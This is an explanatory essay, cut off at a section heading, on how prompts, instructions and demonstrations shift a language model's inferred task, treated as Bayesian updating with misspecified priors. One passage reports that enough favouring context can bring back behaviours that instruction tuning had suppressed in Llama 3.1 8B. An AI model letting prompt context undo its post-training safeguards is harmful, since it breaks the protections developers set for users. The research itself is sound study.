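# Whether more context or instructions lead a model to the intended task when its prior is wrong

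## How a model infers a task from its context

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. People direct it by writing a prompt, from which the model must infer the task. Some tasks were very common in its training and others were rare, so the model strongly favors the common ones. This helps when someone asks for a summary or a translation, but it makes an unusual task harder to infer.

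Farajidizaji and Raina (2026), in *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, gave five models of the Qwen3.5 family the prompt "Classify the sentiment of the following text, then return the opposite sentiment" and two rewordings of it. The correct response to a glowing film review is therefore "negative". Under an ordinary instruction, the smallest model, with 0.8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), labelled 82% of a set of film-review snippets correctly. When asked for the opposite, it still gave the true label for 94% of the snippets it had got right. The largest model, with 27 billion parameters, did so for 9%. For the models in between, phrasing made a large difference. The 9-billion model's failure rate on sentences from financial news averaged 57%, with a standard deviation of 47 points across the three wordings.

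Much larger models also had trouble with odd requests, at least in 2025. For *Inverse IFEval*, Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025) collected 1,012 requests that run against habits models pick up in fine-tuning. One asks for ten pieces of advice with no list and no paragraph breaks. Another sets ten easy questions and allows only five right answers. OpenAI's o3, the best model they tried, scored 76 out of 100 on the English half, and DeepSeek-V3.1 scored zero on the requests for deliberately wrong answers. Written reasoning before the answer seemed to help, since the reasoning version of Qwen3-235B scored 54 and the version without it scored 40. Zhang and colleagues compare the requests to items in an IQ test and don't claim that people often need such things.

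Suppose a model keeps returning the true sentiment. The author might naturally add a firmer instruction, five worked examples, or a page of background on the labelling scheme. Will adding enough of these always lead the model to the intended task?

### Instructions and demonstrations

The author is relying on what is usually called in-context learning, a change in a model's behaviour that its prompt causes while its weights stay fixed. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) made the term standard in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, using GPT-3, OpenAI's model of that year. They conveyed tasks through a written instruction, demonstrations (worked input-output examples in the prompt), or both. A "zero-shot" prompt had only an instruction, a "one-shot" prompt added one demonstration, and a "few-shot" prompt typically had ten to a hundred demonstrations, about as many as GPT-3 could process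 at once.

Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *The broader spectrum of in-context learning*, widened the idea to include any use of earlier text that improves later predictions, provided the model acquired the ability from training across many sequences. This includes instructions, explanations and role prompts ("the masterful French translator...") as well as demonstrations. The wider definition is useful here because a prompt's author may try all of these when the first prompt fails. Together they make up the specification, which is everything in the context meant to convey the intended task. The intended task is the mapping from inputs to outputs that the author wants.

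A specification nearly always leaves gaps, which the model fills with its expectations. For example, Brown and colleagues note that the request "make a table of world records for the 200m dash" doesn't specify the table's format or what belongs in it, and that even careful clarification may not settle everything. They also leave open whether a model learns a new task from its prompt or only recognises one from its training. If it only recognises tasks, it may be unable to do a task that wasn't in its training, however long the prompt.

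### The Bayesian reading

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) starts from a prompt with two complete lines, "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", and a third that breaks off after "Marie Curie was". GPT-3 gives the highest probability to "Polish", though nobody trained it on lists like this. Xie and colleagues argue that this ability comes from training on coherent documents, in which a biography, for example, stays a biography from one sentence to the next. To predict such documents well, a model has to infer from the text so far what sort of document it is in. It infers the task from a prompt in the same way.

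In Bayesian terms, training leaves the model with a hypothesis space, the set of tasks to which it gives more than zero probability. The prior is the weight each task has before the model reads the context. Each task also makes the context more or less probable, and that probability is its likelihood. Multiplying prior by likelihood, and rescaling so that the weights sum to one, gives the posterior, the weight each task has after the context. The answer averages over the posterior:

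p(answer | context) = Σ p(answer | task, context) × p(task | context)

where the sum runs over every task in the hypothesis space. If the posterior gathers on one task, the average reduces to that task's answer.

Theory gives a reason to expect this kind of behaviour. Wakayama and Suzuki (2026), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, use the fact that, under squared error, no predictor has a lower average error than the posterior mean. *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (2025) points out that a model will learn the Bayes-optimal predictor under three conditions: the model is powerful enough, training finds the optimum, and the error from seeing only finite data is negligible. Those are strong assumptions. Even if they hold, the average is taken over the mixture of tasks in training, so the best possible predictor on that mixture can still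 do badly on a request that the mixture almost never contained. A model that reports the true sentiment when asked for the opposite therefore need not be reasoning badly from what it was trained on.

This account describes the model's behaviour and doesn't claim that the network stores a list of tasks and computes Bayes' rule over them. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, calls the inference "amortized", meaning that the heavy computation happens once, during training, and afterwards a single pass through the network approximates the result that Bayes' rule would have given. The Bayesian description fits chat models even more loosely, because developers train them further on instructions and human preferences, with aims other than predicting text. The optimality argument therefore no longer applies directly, and "prior" just means what the model tends to do when the context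 contains little information about the task. Experiments are needed to show how closely real models update in this way.

### What a demonstration is worth

The arithmetic is easiest with only two tasks in play. Call the author's task Reverse (give the opposite sentiment) and its rival Report (give the true one). Bayes' rule in odds form is

p(Reverse | context) / p(Report | context) = [p(Reverse) / p(Report)] × [p(context | Reverse) / p(context | Report)]

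The posterior odds equal the prior odds times the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the context is under Reverse than under Report. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025) models in-context learning as a sum of this form, in which the model starts from the log prior odds and the context adds evidence to them.

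Suppose the odds after training are 1,000 to 1 against Reverse. Suppose also that labelling is sometimes careless, so a glowing review is labelled "negative" nine times in ten under Reverse and one time in ten under Report. Each demonstration that pairs a glowing review with "negative" multiplies the odds in favour of Reverse by nine. After three demonstrations, those odds are 729 to 1,000, so Reverse has a probability of 42%. After four, they are 6,561 to 1,000, or 87%. Averaging over both tasks, the model gives "negative" a probability of 44% for the next glowing review after three demonstrations and 79% after four. Its preferred answer changes at the fourth demonstration, even though that demonstration provides no more evidence than the others.

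An instruction adds to the sum in the same way. If the words "return the opposite sentiment" are 10,000 times more likely under Reverse than under Report, that sentence shifts the odds slightly more than four demonstrations do. The small Qwen models behave as though the ratio were too small to overturn their prior odds. This is only one possible explanation, and Farajidizaji and Raina say that their measurements show when a model fails to comply but not why.

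Real demonstrations vary, so the useful quantity is what one is worth on average. This is the KL divergence (Kullback–Leibler divergence), the average log-likelihood lost per observation by using one distribution, Q, to describe data that come from another, P:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) × log [P(x) / Q(x)]

Reverse labels a glowing review "negative" with probability 0.9 and "positive" with probability 0.1, and Report swaps these probabilities. With natural logarithms, the divergence of Report from Reverse is 0.9 × ln 9 + 0.1 × ln (1/9), or about 1.76. Each demonstration from an author who wants Reverse therefore adds about 1.76 on average to the log odds of Reverse over Report. The average is below ln 9, about 2.20, because one label in ten is a slip that lowers the log odds. The log odds start at −ln 1,000, about −6.91, so four demonstrations bring them to roughly zero on average.

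A vaguer rival task takes more demonstrations to overcome. If the rival assigns labels by coin toss, the KL divergence is only 0.37, and making up the same deficit takes about nineteen demonstrations. KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical, in which case no number of demonstrations changes the odds.

### Three faults in a prior

"The prior is wrong" can mean three different things, and extra context does something different in each case.

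The mildest fault in a prior is to give the intended task too little probability while still including it in the hypothesis space. A few more demonstrations can correct this. If the odds against Reverse rise from a thousand to one to a million to one, the deficit in log-odds only doubles, so it takes eight demonstrations to overcome instead of four.

The intended task may instead have no weight at all. Its posterior probability then stays at zero whatever the context, because zero times any likelihood ratio is zero, and all the probability goes to tasks that already have some weight. Statisticians call a model misspecified when its hypothesis space does not contain the process that produced the data. A language model can be misspecified in this way even though it gives every possible next word some probability above zero. The coin-toss task, for example, gives every reversed label a probability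 of one half, so the author's demonstrations are possible under it even if Reverse has no weight. An author can't tell from a single failed prompt whether the intended task has no weight or very little.

The model may also weight the tasks reasonably but misjudge how likely the context is under each of them. Suppose its training data held so many mislabelled reviews that it treats a contrary label as an even chance under Report. Each contrary demonstration then multiplies the odds against Report by 1.8 when it should multiply them by nine, and it takes twelve demonstrations to overturn the starting odds. If the phrase "classify the sentiment" nearly always came before a true label in training, a model might even treat that instruction as evidence for Report, and repeating it would push the model further from the intended task. Xie and colleagues include a version of this problem in their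 theory. Biographies run from name to nationality to occupation, but their prompt jumps from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", which is improbable under every hypothesis, including the right one.

Misjudged likelihoods are distinct from a wrong prior over tasks. A statistician would probably call them misspecification, since no hypothesis then describes the context correctly, but they are worth separating from other kinds because the model can still find the intended mapping. In practice, their effects can be indistinguishable from those of too little prior weight. Zhao works through a case in which the task is an unknown set of linear coefficients and the examples are noisy. The best prediction pulls the estimated coefficients toward zero by an amount that depends only on λ = σ²/τ², where σ² is the variance of the noise and τ² is how widely the prior expects the coefficients to vary. A model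 that puts τ² at a quarter of its true value has too narrow a prior, while one that puts σ² at four times its true value misjudges the likelihoods, but both have the same λ and so make the same prediction for every prompt.

### The argument for convergence

The case for adding context rests on four premises.

1. The intended task is in the model's hypothesis space.
2. The context separates the intended task from every rival in that space.
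3. The model revises its weights on the tasks as the evidence warrants.
4. The model can carry out the task it has inferred.

If all four conditions hold, the model's answers converge on those of the intended task as the context grows, no matter how little weight the model gave that task at the start.

Suppose the prior gives the intended task some weight, there are finitely many rival tasks, and the demonstrations are independent and distinguish the intended task from each rival. The intended task then starts with at most a finite log-odds deficit against each rival, and each demonstration adds evidence in its favor, equal on average to the KL divergence between the two tasks. This evidence grows in proportion to the number of demonstrations and eventually exceeds any finite deficit, so the correct posterior concentrates on the intended task. A model that updates correctly will therefore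 infer the intended task, and it will give the right answers if it can also do the task. Xie and colleagues prove a version of this, assuming that the prompt's task lies in the model's family of concepts and that each example carries more signal than the error added by the prompt's unnatural format.

A prior that gives the intended task too little weight violates none of the premises. The prompt's author only has to write a longer prompt to overcome it, which is much of the argument's appeal. A prior that gives the task no weight violates premise 1. Misjudged likelihoods violate premise 3, though this is harmless when they only slow the model down in identifying the task.

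Premise 2 depends heavily on what the author writes in the prompt. As Zhao notes, any finite set of demonstrations fits many functions that give different outputs for the next input, and the prior determines which one the model follows. Zhao therefore distinguishes prompts that lack the evidence from models that fail to use the evidence they have. Wakayama and Suzuki make a similar distinction exact. In their setting, the error is the sum of the uncertainty about the task that would remain for any predictor and the gap between the trained model and the best predictor. More demonstrations reduce the uncertainty. When the inputs stop resembling those of pretraining, the added error comes from the gap.

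Premise 4 is about ability, which a model can't gain from evidence about the task. Farajidizaji and Raina also asked their models to double the answers to arithmetic word problems. On one set of problems, the 0.8-billion-parameter model found the undoubled answer only 9% of the time. It could have correctly inferred that it should double the answer and still have had no correct answer to double on most of those problems.

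## When the intended task has a low but positive prior

If the intended task has any prior weight at all, the argument for convergence can succeed, and it also yields an estimate of how much context the author needs. Call the intended task A and a rival B, and suppose the author draws n demonstrations, x₁ to xₙ, independently from A. In logarithms, Bayes' rule becomes

log [p(A | x₁…xₙ) / p(B | x₁…xₙ)] = log [p(A) / p(B)] + Σ log [p(xᵢ | A) / p(xᵢ | B)]

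The sum grows by KL(A‖B) per demonstration on average, so the two tasks draw level when

n ≈ log [p(B) / p(A)] / KL(A‖B)

Suppose the prior odds are a million to one against A, and every demonstration is twice as probable under A as under B. The log odds against A start at ln 1,000,000, or 13.8, and each demonstration reduces them by ln 2, or 0.69, so A and B become about equally probable after 20 demonstrations. After 27, the odds are 134 to 1 in favour of A, a probability of just over 99%. If the prior odds were a billion to one against A, reaching the same probability would take only about ten more demonstrations.

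Weak demonstrations cost far more than a low prior does. The table gives the number of demonstrations that bring the odds at least level.

| Prior odds against A | Each twice as probable under A | Each 10% more probable | Each 1% more probable |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thousand to one | 10 | 73 | 695 |
| A million to one | 20 | 145 | 1,389 |
| A trillion to one | 40 | 290 | 2,777 |

These counts assume that every demonstration provides the same amount of evidence. When one label in ten is wrong, as with the careless labels in the Reverse and Report example, eight demonstrations overcome million-to-one odds on average. But those eight put Reverse ahead only if all their labels are right, which happens 43% of the time. Thirteen demonstrations put it ahead 97% of the time. An author who can't check the labels should therefore use more demonstrations than the average suggests. When there are several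 rival tasks, the one whose predictions are closest to those of the intended task usually takes the most demonstrations to eliminate.

In *Demonstrations, CoT, and Prompting*, Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026) show that the choice of demonstrations can make a large difference. They asked two Qwen models to name a sport associated with a country. Some prompts used sports distinctive of the country, which make the rule clear, and others used sports that several rules could explain. The larger model, with 235 billion parameters, scored 60% with eight distinctive demonstrations and 20% with eight ambiguous ones. The gap generally widened as they added demonstrations, as expected if each distinctive one provides more evidence.

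A misleading instruction also enters the sum. If its wording is a thousand times more probable under B than under the intended task, offsetting it takes about ten more demonstrations that are each twice as probable under the intended task. Tong and colleagues prove that, with finitely many distinguishable tasks that all have positive prior weight, the ideal prediction approaches that of the intended task exponentially fast in the number of demonstrations, even after a wrong instruction. The result covers a single, fixed wrong instruction. If every demonstration comes with a different wrong instruction, their error bound no longer shrinks to zero. This makes sense, because each new instruction can cancel some of the evidence that its demonstration adds.

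They also tested the larger Qwen model on three-digit additions written with a multiplication sign, where the demonstrations still gave the sum as the answer. They measured how strongly the output responded to small changes in the sign's representation. This sensitivity was very high at first and fell over 50 demonstrations, but it rose when the wrong sign varied at random. The measure is only indirect evidence about whether the model had found the right task.

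### What the theorems guarantee

The derivation above treats demonstrations as independent, but a language model trained on coherent documents would not, so it would assign low probability to every join between unrelated examples. Xie and colleagues proved that the model can still infer the intended task. In their setting, each task, or "concept", is a hidden Markov model, a process that moves at random between unseen states and emits a word from each. Each training document comes from one concept. A prompt consists of n separate examples of k words each, all from one concept, with a delimiter such as a line break between them. They assume that the model has learned the training distribution exactly and that its prior gives every concept, including the prompt's, positive probability.

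Their proof compares each rival concept θ with the true one, θ*, through the average log-likelihood ratio per example. If that average settles at a negative number, the rival's weight relative to θ* shrinks exponentially with n. The unnatural joins add an error to the average, which the proof bounds by a constant per example. This leads to what they call the distinguishability condition:

Σ KLⱼ(θ*‖θ) > ε_start + ε_delim

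The left side sums the divergence between the two concepts' predictions for the second through k-th words of an example. The right side allows for the example's odd beginning and the delimiter. If every rival concept satisfies the condition, the model's top answer converges to the best possible answer as n goes to infinity.

The condition doesn't depend on the size of the prior, since any positive prior is enough in the limit, or on the number of examples. The allowance for error recurs with every example, so it grows as fast as the evidence, and adding more examples can't make up for too little signal in each one. Longer examples can, because their extra words add to the left side and leave the right side unchanged. The condition is sufficient for convergence but may not be necessary. Where it fails, Xie and colleagues show, under further assumptions, that the remaining excess error shrinks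 roughly as 1/k, where k is the length of each example, because the surviving rivals make predictions close to the right ones.

They checked the theory on small networks trained on synthetic text from five concepts. Accuracy rose with both the number and the length of examples, but it stayed below what the theorem allows in the limit. With 64 examples of ten words and the smallest vocabulary, a 12-layer transformer (the type of network behind most language models) reached 81% and a 16-layer one 85%. A predictor that had fully identified the concept would have scored 100%, because the correct answer was always the most probable word. Reordering the same four examples changed accuracy by 10 to 40 points, although the theory sums the evidence from the examples, so their order should not matter. In some settings the first few examples lowered accuracy before further ones restored it. The experiment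 supports the claim that examples identify a task, but it did not test a very low prior, because all five concepts were equally common.

An author also needs to know how many examples are enough, and a result about infinitely many doesn't settle that. Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023), in *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, gave the first guarantee for a finite number. They show that the number of examples needed grows no faster than a polynomial in the inverse of two tolerances, one for error and one for the chance of an unlucky draw of examples. Their result holds for a much wider class of tasks than hidden Markov models and allows for imperfect training. It requires every task's prior to be at least some fixed positive number. Without that minimum, they write, a task could be "nearly impossible to recognize". This is consistent with million-to-one odds taking few examples to overcome.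 Any particular positive prior takes a finite number of examples to overcome, but no single number is enough for every positive prior.

A theorem from 2025, in *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?*, makes the cost of a low prior explicit. Let π(θ*) be the prior weight on the true task and T the number of observations in the context. If π(θ*) is positive, then

expected divergence ≤ [(1 + ρ) / (1 − ρ)] × log [1/π(θ*)] / T + O(log T / T)

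The left side is the average difference per observation between the true task's predictions and those of a task drawn from the posterior. This difference is measured by Rényi divergence, a relative of KL divergence with an adjustable order ρ, here between 0 and 1. The last term shrinks roughly as log T / T and hardly depends on the prior. At ρ = 1/2 the constant is 3, so a prior of one in a million contributes at most about 41/T. Squaring that prior, to one in a trillion, doubles the contribution, and doubling the context then halves it.

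This bound falls as 1/T, much more slowly than the exponential rate of Tong and colleagues, mainly because it also covers continuous families of tasks. If a task is a set of coefficients, there are always other sets so close to it that the context provides little evidence to distinguish them, but confusing them makes the predictions only slightly worse. The theorem also allows observations that depend on one another, as words in a text do. It describes an ideal Bayesian predictor, so a trained model benefits only to the extent that it approximates one.

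The training distribution sets π(θ*), and the shape of its tails matters most for unusual tasks. Suppose a single number θ describes each task, and common tasks lie near zero. If the prior is bell-shaped, proportional to exp(−θ²), its contribution to the error grows as θ*²/T. If it is a Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, which gives extreme values far more weight, its contribution grows only as 4 log|θ*|/T. At θ* = 10, these leading terms are 100/T and about 9/T, so the bell-shaped prior would need roughly eleven times as much context to shrink its term to the same size.

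Transformers trained on linear regression showed the same tendency. Models trained on bell-shaped task distributions did best on test tasks close to the training ones, while heavier-tailed distributions worked best for distant tasks. The advantage of heavier tails disappeared when the training set contained few distinct tasks, because models need more tasks to generalise well from heavier-tailed distributions. These experiments measured prediction error on numerical problems, so they are only indirect evidence of how a language model identifies a task from words.

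### Predicting the learning curve

Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, turned the theory into a curve that can be fitted to a model's behaviour. The probability that the model gives to the next correct example, after n of them, is

p(n) = [ρ⁺(P⁺)^(Kn+1) + ρ⁻(P⁻)^(Kn+1)] / [ρ⁺(P⁺)^(Kn) + ρ⁻(P⁻)^(Kn)]

The demonstrated task and the alternatives become equally probable after n = log(ρ⁻/ρ⁺) / [K log(P⁺/P⁻)] examples, where ρ⁺ and ρ⁻ are their respective priors, P⁺ and P⁻ are the probabilities of each example under them, and K is the efficiency of learning, or how many Bayesian updates one example is worth. This is the earlier estimate with K included. A model with K = 1/2 needs twice as many examples as one with K = 1.

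When the prior is low, the formula implies that the probability of a correct example barely changes over many initial examples. With prior odds of a million to one against the intended task, K = 1, P⁺ = 0.8 and P⁻ = 0.4, that probability starts at 0.40. It still rounds to 0.40 after ten examples, although the prompt already contains half the necessary evidence. It reaches 0.60 after 20 examples and 0.80 after 27. Someone writing the prompt who stopped at ten examples could not tell this task from one the model could never infer.

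On small models trained on synthetic text like that of Xie and colleagues, the Bayesian curve fitted about as well as two power laws and a logistic curve, and it predicted best. When each was fitted to the first 5% of every measured curve, the Bayesian curve's average error on the rest was 4.9% of the mean, against 6.2% for the better power law and 8.1% for the logistic curve. The fitted priors were roughly equal across the five concepts, matching the training data, and K tended to rise with the length of the examples.

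The evidence from real language models is weaker. Across seven instruction-tuned Gemma and Llama models with 1 to 405 billion parameters, average errors ranged from 16.0% for the logistic curve to 16.8% for the simple power law, with the Bayesian curve at 16.3%. Most differences were not statistically significant. Arora and colleagues conclude that the models' behaviour is compatible with Bayesian learning, but say they haven't proved that the models are Bayesian.

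They also used the fitted terms to study post-training, the later stage in which developers encourage some behaviours and discourage others. In the small models, modest fine-tuning towards one concept greatly lowered the prior on the others but left the model's knowledge of them largely intact. Larger models needed more fine-tuning before the discouraged concepts stopped returning in context. A second method, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected outputs, changed more of the model's knowledge.

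They found that instruction tuning had lowered Llama 3.1 8B's prior on several unwanted behaviours relative to the base model, yet enough context favouring a behaviour could still raise its posterior to near the maximum. The same mechanism lets a prompt writer get the model to do a legitimate but unusual task. This interpretation assumes that the fitted terms are real priors, which is less secure for Llama than for the synthetic models, where the fitted terms could be checked against the true prior.

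### When the context window is finite

A prior can be positive and still be too small to help. Suppose an author has sorted 1,000 products into two bins with no pattern, and the model spreads its prior evenly over every possible sorting. The right sorting has a prior probability of about 10⁻³⁰¹, and each demonstration rules out half of the sortings that remain. The model can only guess about any product that the prompt leaves out. It converges on the right sorting only once the prompt lists all 1,000 products, and by then it is no more useful to the author than a lookup table.

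The objection is much weaker for a task that has a pattern and was only rare in training. A context window of 200,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) holds 4,000 demonstrations of 50 tokens each. Even if each demonstration is only 1% more probable under the intended task, together they overcome odds of about 10¹⁷ to one against that task. A low prior alone would therefore seldom cause an ideal Bayesian learner to run out of context.

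Real models may get less from a long prompt, since Bigelow and colleagues model the evidence as growing more slowly than the number of examples. *Belief or Circuitry?* (2026) uses a similar model and derives the context length at which belief tips towards a hypothesis:

N* = (−b/γ)^(1/(1−α))

where b is the starting log odds (negative for an unlikely hypothesis), γ is the strength of the evidence and α is the rate at which its value declines. With α = 0 this is the simple ratio from the start of the section. With α = 1/2, chosen here only for illustration, the ratio is squared. The 20 demonstrations that overcame million-to-one odds become about 400, and the 145 weaker ones become 21,000, or just over a million tokens at 50 tokens each. Arora and colleagues also found that many models' performance degraded near the end of the context window, and they discarded the last tenth of it from their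 analysis.

Under such discounting, more informative demonstrations shorten the required prompt by more than they would for an ideal learner. At α = 1/2, doubling the evidence in each demonstration cuts the required length to a quarter.

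## When the intended task is missing from the hypothesis space

If Reverse is removed from the model's hypothesis space, only Report and the coin-toss task remain. The author still wants opposite sentiments. Report's KL divergence from Reverse was about 1.76 nats (units based on the natural logarithm) and the coin toss's was 0.37, so each demonstration moves the log odds towards the coin toss by 1.39 on average. If Report starts out a thousand times more probable, the two are equally probable after about five demonstrations, and after ten the coin toss is about a thousand times more probable.

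By then the demonstrations have raised the model's probability of "negative" for a glowing review from one tenth to about one half. The author wanted nine tenths, but more demonstrations won't raise the probability further.

Similarly, whenever premise 1 of the argument for convergence fails, the posterior moves towards the KL-nearest hypothesis, the one in the hypothesis space with the smallest KL divergence from the process that produced the data. Berk (1966) gave an early version of this result in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showing that the posterior concentrates on a set of hypotheses, the "asymptotic carrier". This set may contain more than one hypothesis, and the posterior need not converge within it.

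### Where the posterior goes

With finitely many hypotheses, the proof is short. Let P be the distribution that the demonstrations come from, and let A and B be two hypotheses with positive prior weight, neither equal to P. Dividing the logarithmic form of Bayes' rule by n makes the prior term shrink to zero as n grows. By the law of large numbers, the average log-likelihood ratio approaches its mean under P, which is KL(P‖B) − KL(P‖A). If A is closer to P in KL divergence, this difference is positive and the posterior odds of A over B grow exponentially. The convergence in the previous section is the special case in which A equals P and KL(P‖A) is zero. The derivation requires only that A describe the data better than B does, so A may still describe the data poorly.

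A language model's hypothesis space is probably closer to a continuum than to a short list. For infinite spaces, Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006) proved in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* that, under suitable conditions, the posterior weight on all hypotheses further than any fixed distance from P*, the hypothesis nearest the truth, goes to zero. The divergence of P* from the truth must be finite, and the prior must give positive weight to every neighbourhood of P*, meaning the hypotheses that predict the data almost as well as P* does. The space also can't be too complex, as measured by how many convex sets (sets closed under mixing) it takes to cover the hypotheses far from P*.

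Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin (2013), in *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models*, give a simpler proof that shows what each condition is for. The posterior weight of a set S of inferior hypotheses is the prior-weighted likelihood of the data over S, divided by the same quantity over the whole space. They then divide both the numerator and the denominator by the likelihood under P*. The resulting denominator shrinks more slowly than any exponential because the neighbours of P* have some prior weight.

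To bound the numerator, suppose that S is convex and that every member falls short of P* by at least some fixed margin. Then, for some α between 0 and 1 and some δ > 0, the average of (p/p*)^α over the true data is at most e^(−δ) for every p in S. After n observations, the corresponding average is at most e^(−nδ), even for a mixture of members of S. Markov's inequality, which limits how often a non-negative quantity can far exceed its average, then implies that the numerator almost certainly shrinks exponentially, so the fraction goes to zero. The hypotheses far from P* don't usually form one convex set, so the proof covers them with several and applies the argument to each. This works only if the number of sets doesn't grow too fast, which is why complexity matters.

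*Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models* (Shalizi, 2009) gives an example of a hypothesis space that is too rich. For every possible sequence, the space contains a hypothesis that the sequence will repeat forever. Whatever the data so far, one of these hypotheses fits them perfectly, better than P* does. It fails as soon as the data stop repeating, but then another such hypothesis fits the longer sequence. Unless the prior gives these hypotheses very little weight, they dominate the posterior without ever predicting anything useful. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2014) showed that concentration can also fail in regression, a less contrived problem.

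Sometimes the nearest hypothesis is what the user wanted. Kleijn and van der Vaart consider a learner that estimates a curve from noisy points and wrongly assumes that the noise is bell-shaped. Under their conditions, the learner still converges on the right curve because it is wrong only about the noise. Problems arise when the hypothesis space doesn't contain the right rule.

### Data that depend on one another

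These proofs assume independent observations, and the parts of a prompt are not independent. An instruction makes some demonstrations more likely than others, and a later example may refer back to an earlier one. Shalizi extended the result to such data by replacing the KL divergence per observation with a long-run rate:

h(θ) = lim (1/t) E log [p(x₁…xₜ) / f_θ(x₁…xₜ)]

Here p is the true probability of the whole sequence and f_θ is its probability under hypothesis θ. A weaker requirement replaces the law of large numbers. The average log-likelihood ratio for each hypothesis must converge to −h(θ) as the sequence lengthens. If h* is the lowest rate h(θ) that the hypothesis space allows, the posterior density at θ behaves roughly like exp(−t[h(θ) − h*]). Hypotheses with higher rates lose weight exponentially, as they do with independent data.

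Shalizi compares the process to natural selection without mutation. Weight shifts from hypotheses that predict badly to those that predict well, but no new hypotheses appear.

The theorem also limits the error in the learner's predictions. Their squared Hellinger distance from the true ones (a measure of how far apart two distributions are) eventually stays below any value greater than h*. A missing task therefore does little harm if the space contains a very close neighbour. In Shalizi's example, the data are strings of 0s and 1s in which the 1s always come in blocks of even length. The hypotheses are Markov chains, which predict the next symbol from a fixed number of preceding ones. None is correct, because no fixed number of symbols is enough to tell whether a long block of 1s has reached an even length. But chains that use more symbols come ever closer, so h* is zero. The posterior never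 settles, because a longer chain can always improve on the current favourite, but the predictions converge on the true ones. Every chain still gives some probability to every string, including impossible ones such as 010.

It is harder to tell whether a prompt meets the theorem's conditions, because they depend on the prior and the data together and nobody can check them from the prior alone. Shalizi also notes that updating can hardly succeed if a hypothesis's past fit doesn't predict its future fit. A long run of similar demonstrations probably comes close enough to meeting the conditions. In a prompt that moves from an instruction to background documents and then to three examples, a hypothesis's average fit may never stabilize, and the prompt writer can then learn little from the theorem.

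### A coin that fits neither hypothesis

Huszár's *Non-identifiable behaviour of meta-learned Bayesian inference*, a research note on sequence models, gives a simple example of how a model can be certain without being right. A model trains on sequences of coin flips. Each sequence comes from a coin whose probability of heads is either 1/3 or 2/3. The model is then given a sequence from a fair coin.

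Heads are twice as probable under the 2/3 hypothesis as under the 1/3 hypothesis, and tails are half as probable. With equal starting weights, an exact Bayesian learner therefore has posterior odds of

p(2/3 | flips) / p(1/3 | flips) = 2^(heads − tails)

Four more heads than tails give odds of 16 to 1 for the 2/3 hypothesis, or a probability of 94%. With a fair coin, the difference between heads and tails is a random walk whose typical size grows with the square root of the number of flips. After 100 flips, there is a 76% chance that the learner is at least 94% sure of one of the hypotheses. After 1,000 flips, the chance is 92%, and in about half of sequences that long the odds are at least four million to one. Both hypotheses are equally wrong, so chance determines which one the learner favors. The random walk also keeps returning to zero, so the learner keeps switching between hypotheses,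 though the intervals between switches tend to lengthen.

Giordano (2025), in *Bayesian plug–in estimators and model selection*, explains the growing certainty with a similar pair of hypotheses, 0.45 and 0.55. The average log-likelihood difference per flip shrinks towards zero because the two hypotheses fit equally well, but only at the rate 1/√n. Bayes' rule multiplies that average by n, so the log odds grow like √n. Huggins and Miller (2020), in *Reproducible Model Selection Using Bagged Posteriors*, prove that the posterior probability of either of two equally good hypotheses is equally likely to end up near 0 or near 1, rather than settling at one half.

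Exact ties are rare, but a near tie behaves like one for a long time. If the true rate of heads is 0.51, the 2/3 hypothesis is slightly nearer, so the learner must eventually favor it. The last column shows how often the learner is confident in the other hypothesis instead.

| Flips | Fair coin: at least 94% sure of either hypothesis | True rate 0.51: at least 94% sure of the worse one |
|---|---|---|
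| 100 | 76% | 31% |
| 1,000 | 92% | 23% |
| 10,000 | 98% | 2% |

Huggins and Miller describe the same problem in the reconstruction of evolutionary trees, where small changes to the data or the model can reverse a confident conclusion. If a prompt leaves two wrong tasks nearly tied, a language model might firmly follow one reading of the prompt and then, after a few more examples, follow the other just as firmly.

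More data can worsen a learner's predictions even when one hypothesis is clearly closest to the truth. Suppose the true rate of heads is 0.55. At equal weights the learner predicts heads with probability 0.50, and its excess log loss, the average amount by which its log loss exceeds that of a perfect predictor, is 0.005 nats per flip. The KL-nearest hypothesis is 2/3, with a divergence of 0.029, against 0.099 for 1/3. After 100 flips, heads outnumber tails by ten on average, which gives odds of about a thousand to one in favor of 2/3. By then the prediction has moved from 0.50 to almost 0.667, and the excess loss has risen nearly sixfold, to 0.029. Updating worsens the predictions in this way for any true rate between about 0.415 and 0.585. Outside that range, it improves them, because the truth is closer to one of the hypotheses than to their average.

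The learner could notice the problem by comparing its favoured hypothesis, which implies 67% heads, with the data, which contain 55%. A careful statistician would run this check, but it is not part of Bayes' rule. Shalizi's *Some Bayesian Finger-Puzzle Exercises* (2009) illustrates this with a learner that assumes bell-shaped data with a variance of one and tries to find the mean. The true data have a mean of zero and a variance of two. With more observations, the learner becomes certain that the mean is zero and the variance one, even though the sample variance approaches two. Berk's *Consistency a Posteriori* (1970) gives conditions under which a posterior converges on a single hypothesis, as this one does, but such convergence doesn't indicate whether the hypothesis is any good.

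An error in one part of a model can also distort what the model infers from good evidence in another. Jacob, Murray and colleagues (2017), in *Better together?*, studied statistical models built from linked modules, such as one for how the body processes a drug and one for how the drug affects the body. Scientists often trust the first module more. If the second is wrong, its data can distort estimates in the first, so some analysts prevent the second module's data from influencing the first. Similarly, if a language model can only interpret a background document through a mistaken hypothesis, the document might undo what clear demonstrations in the prompt had established, even if every sentence in it is true and relevant.

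### The nearest hypothesis and the intended one

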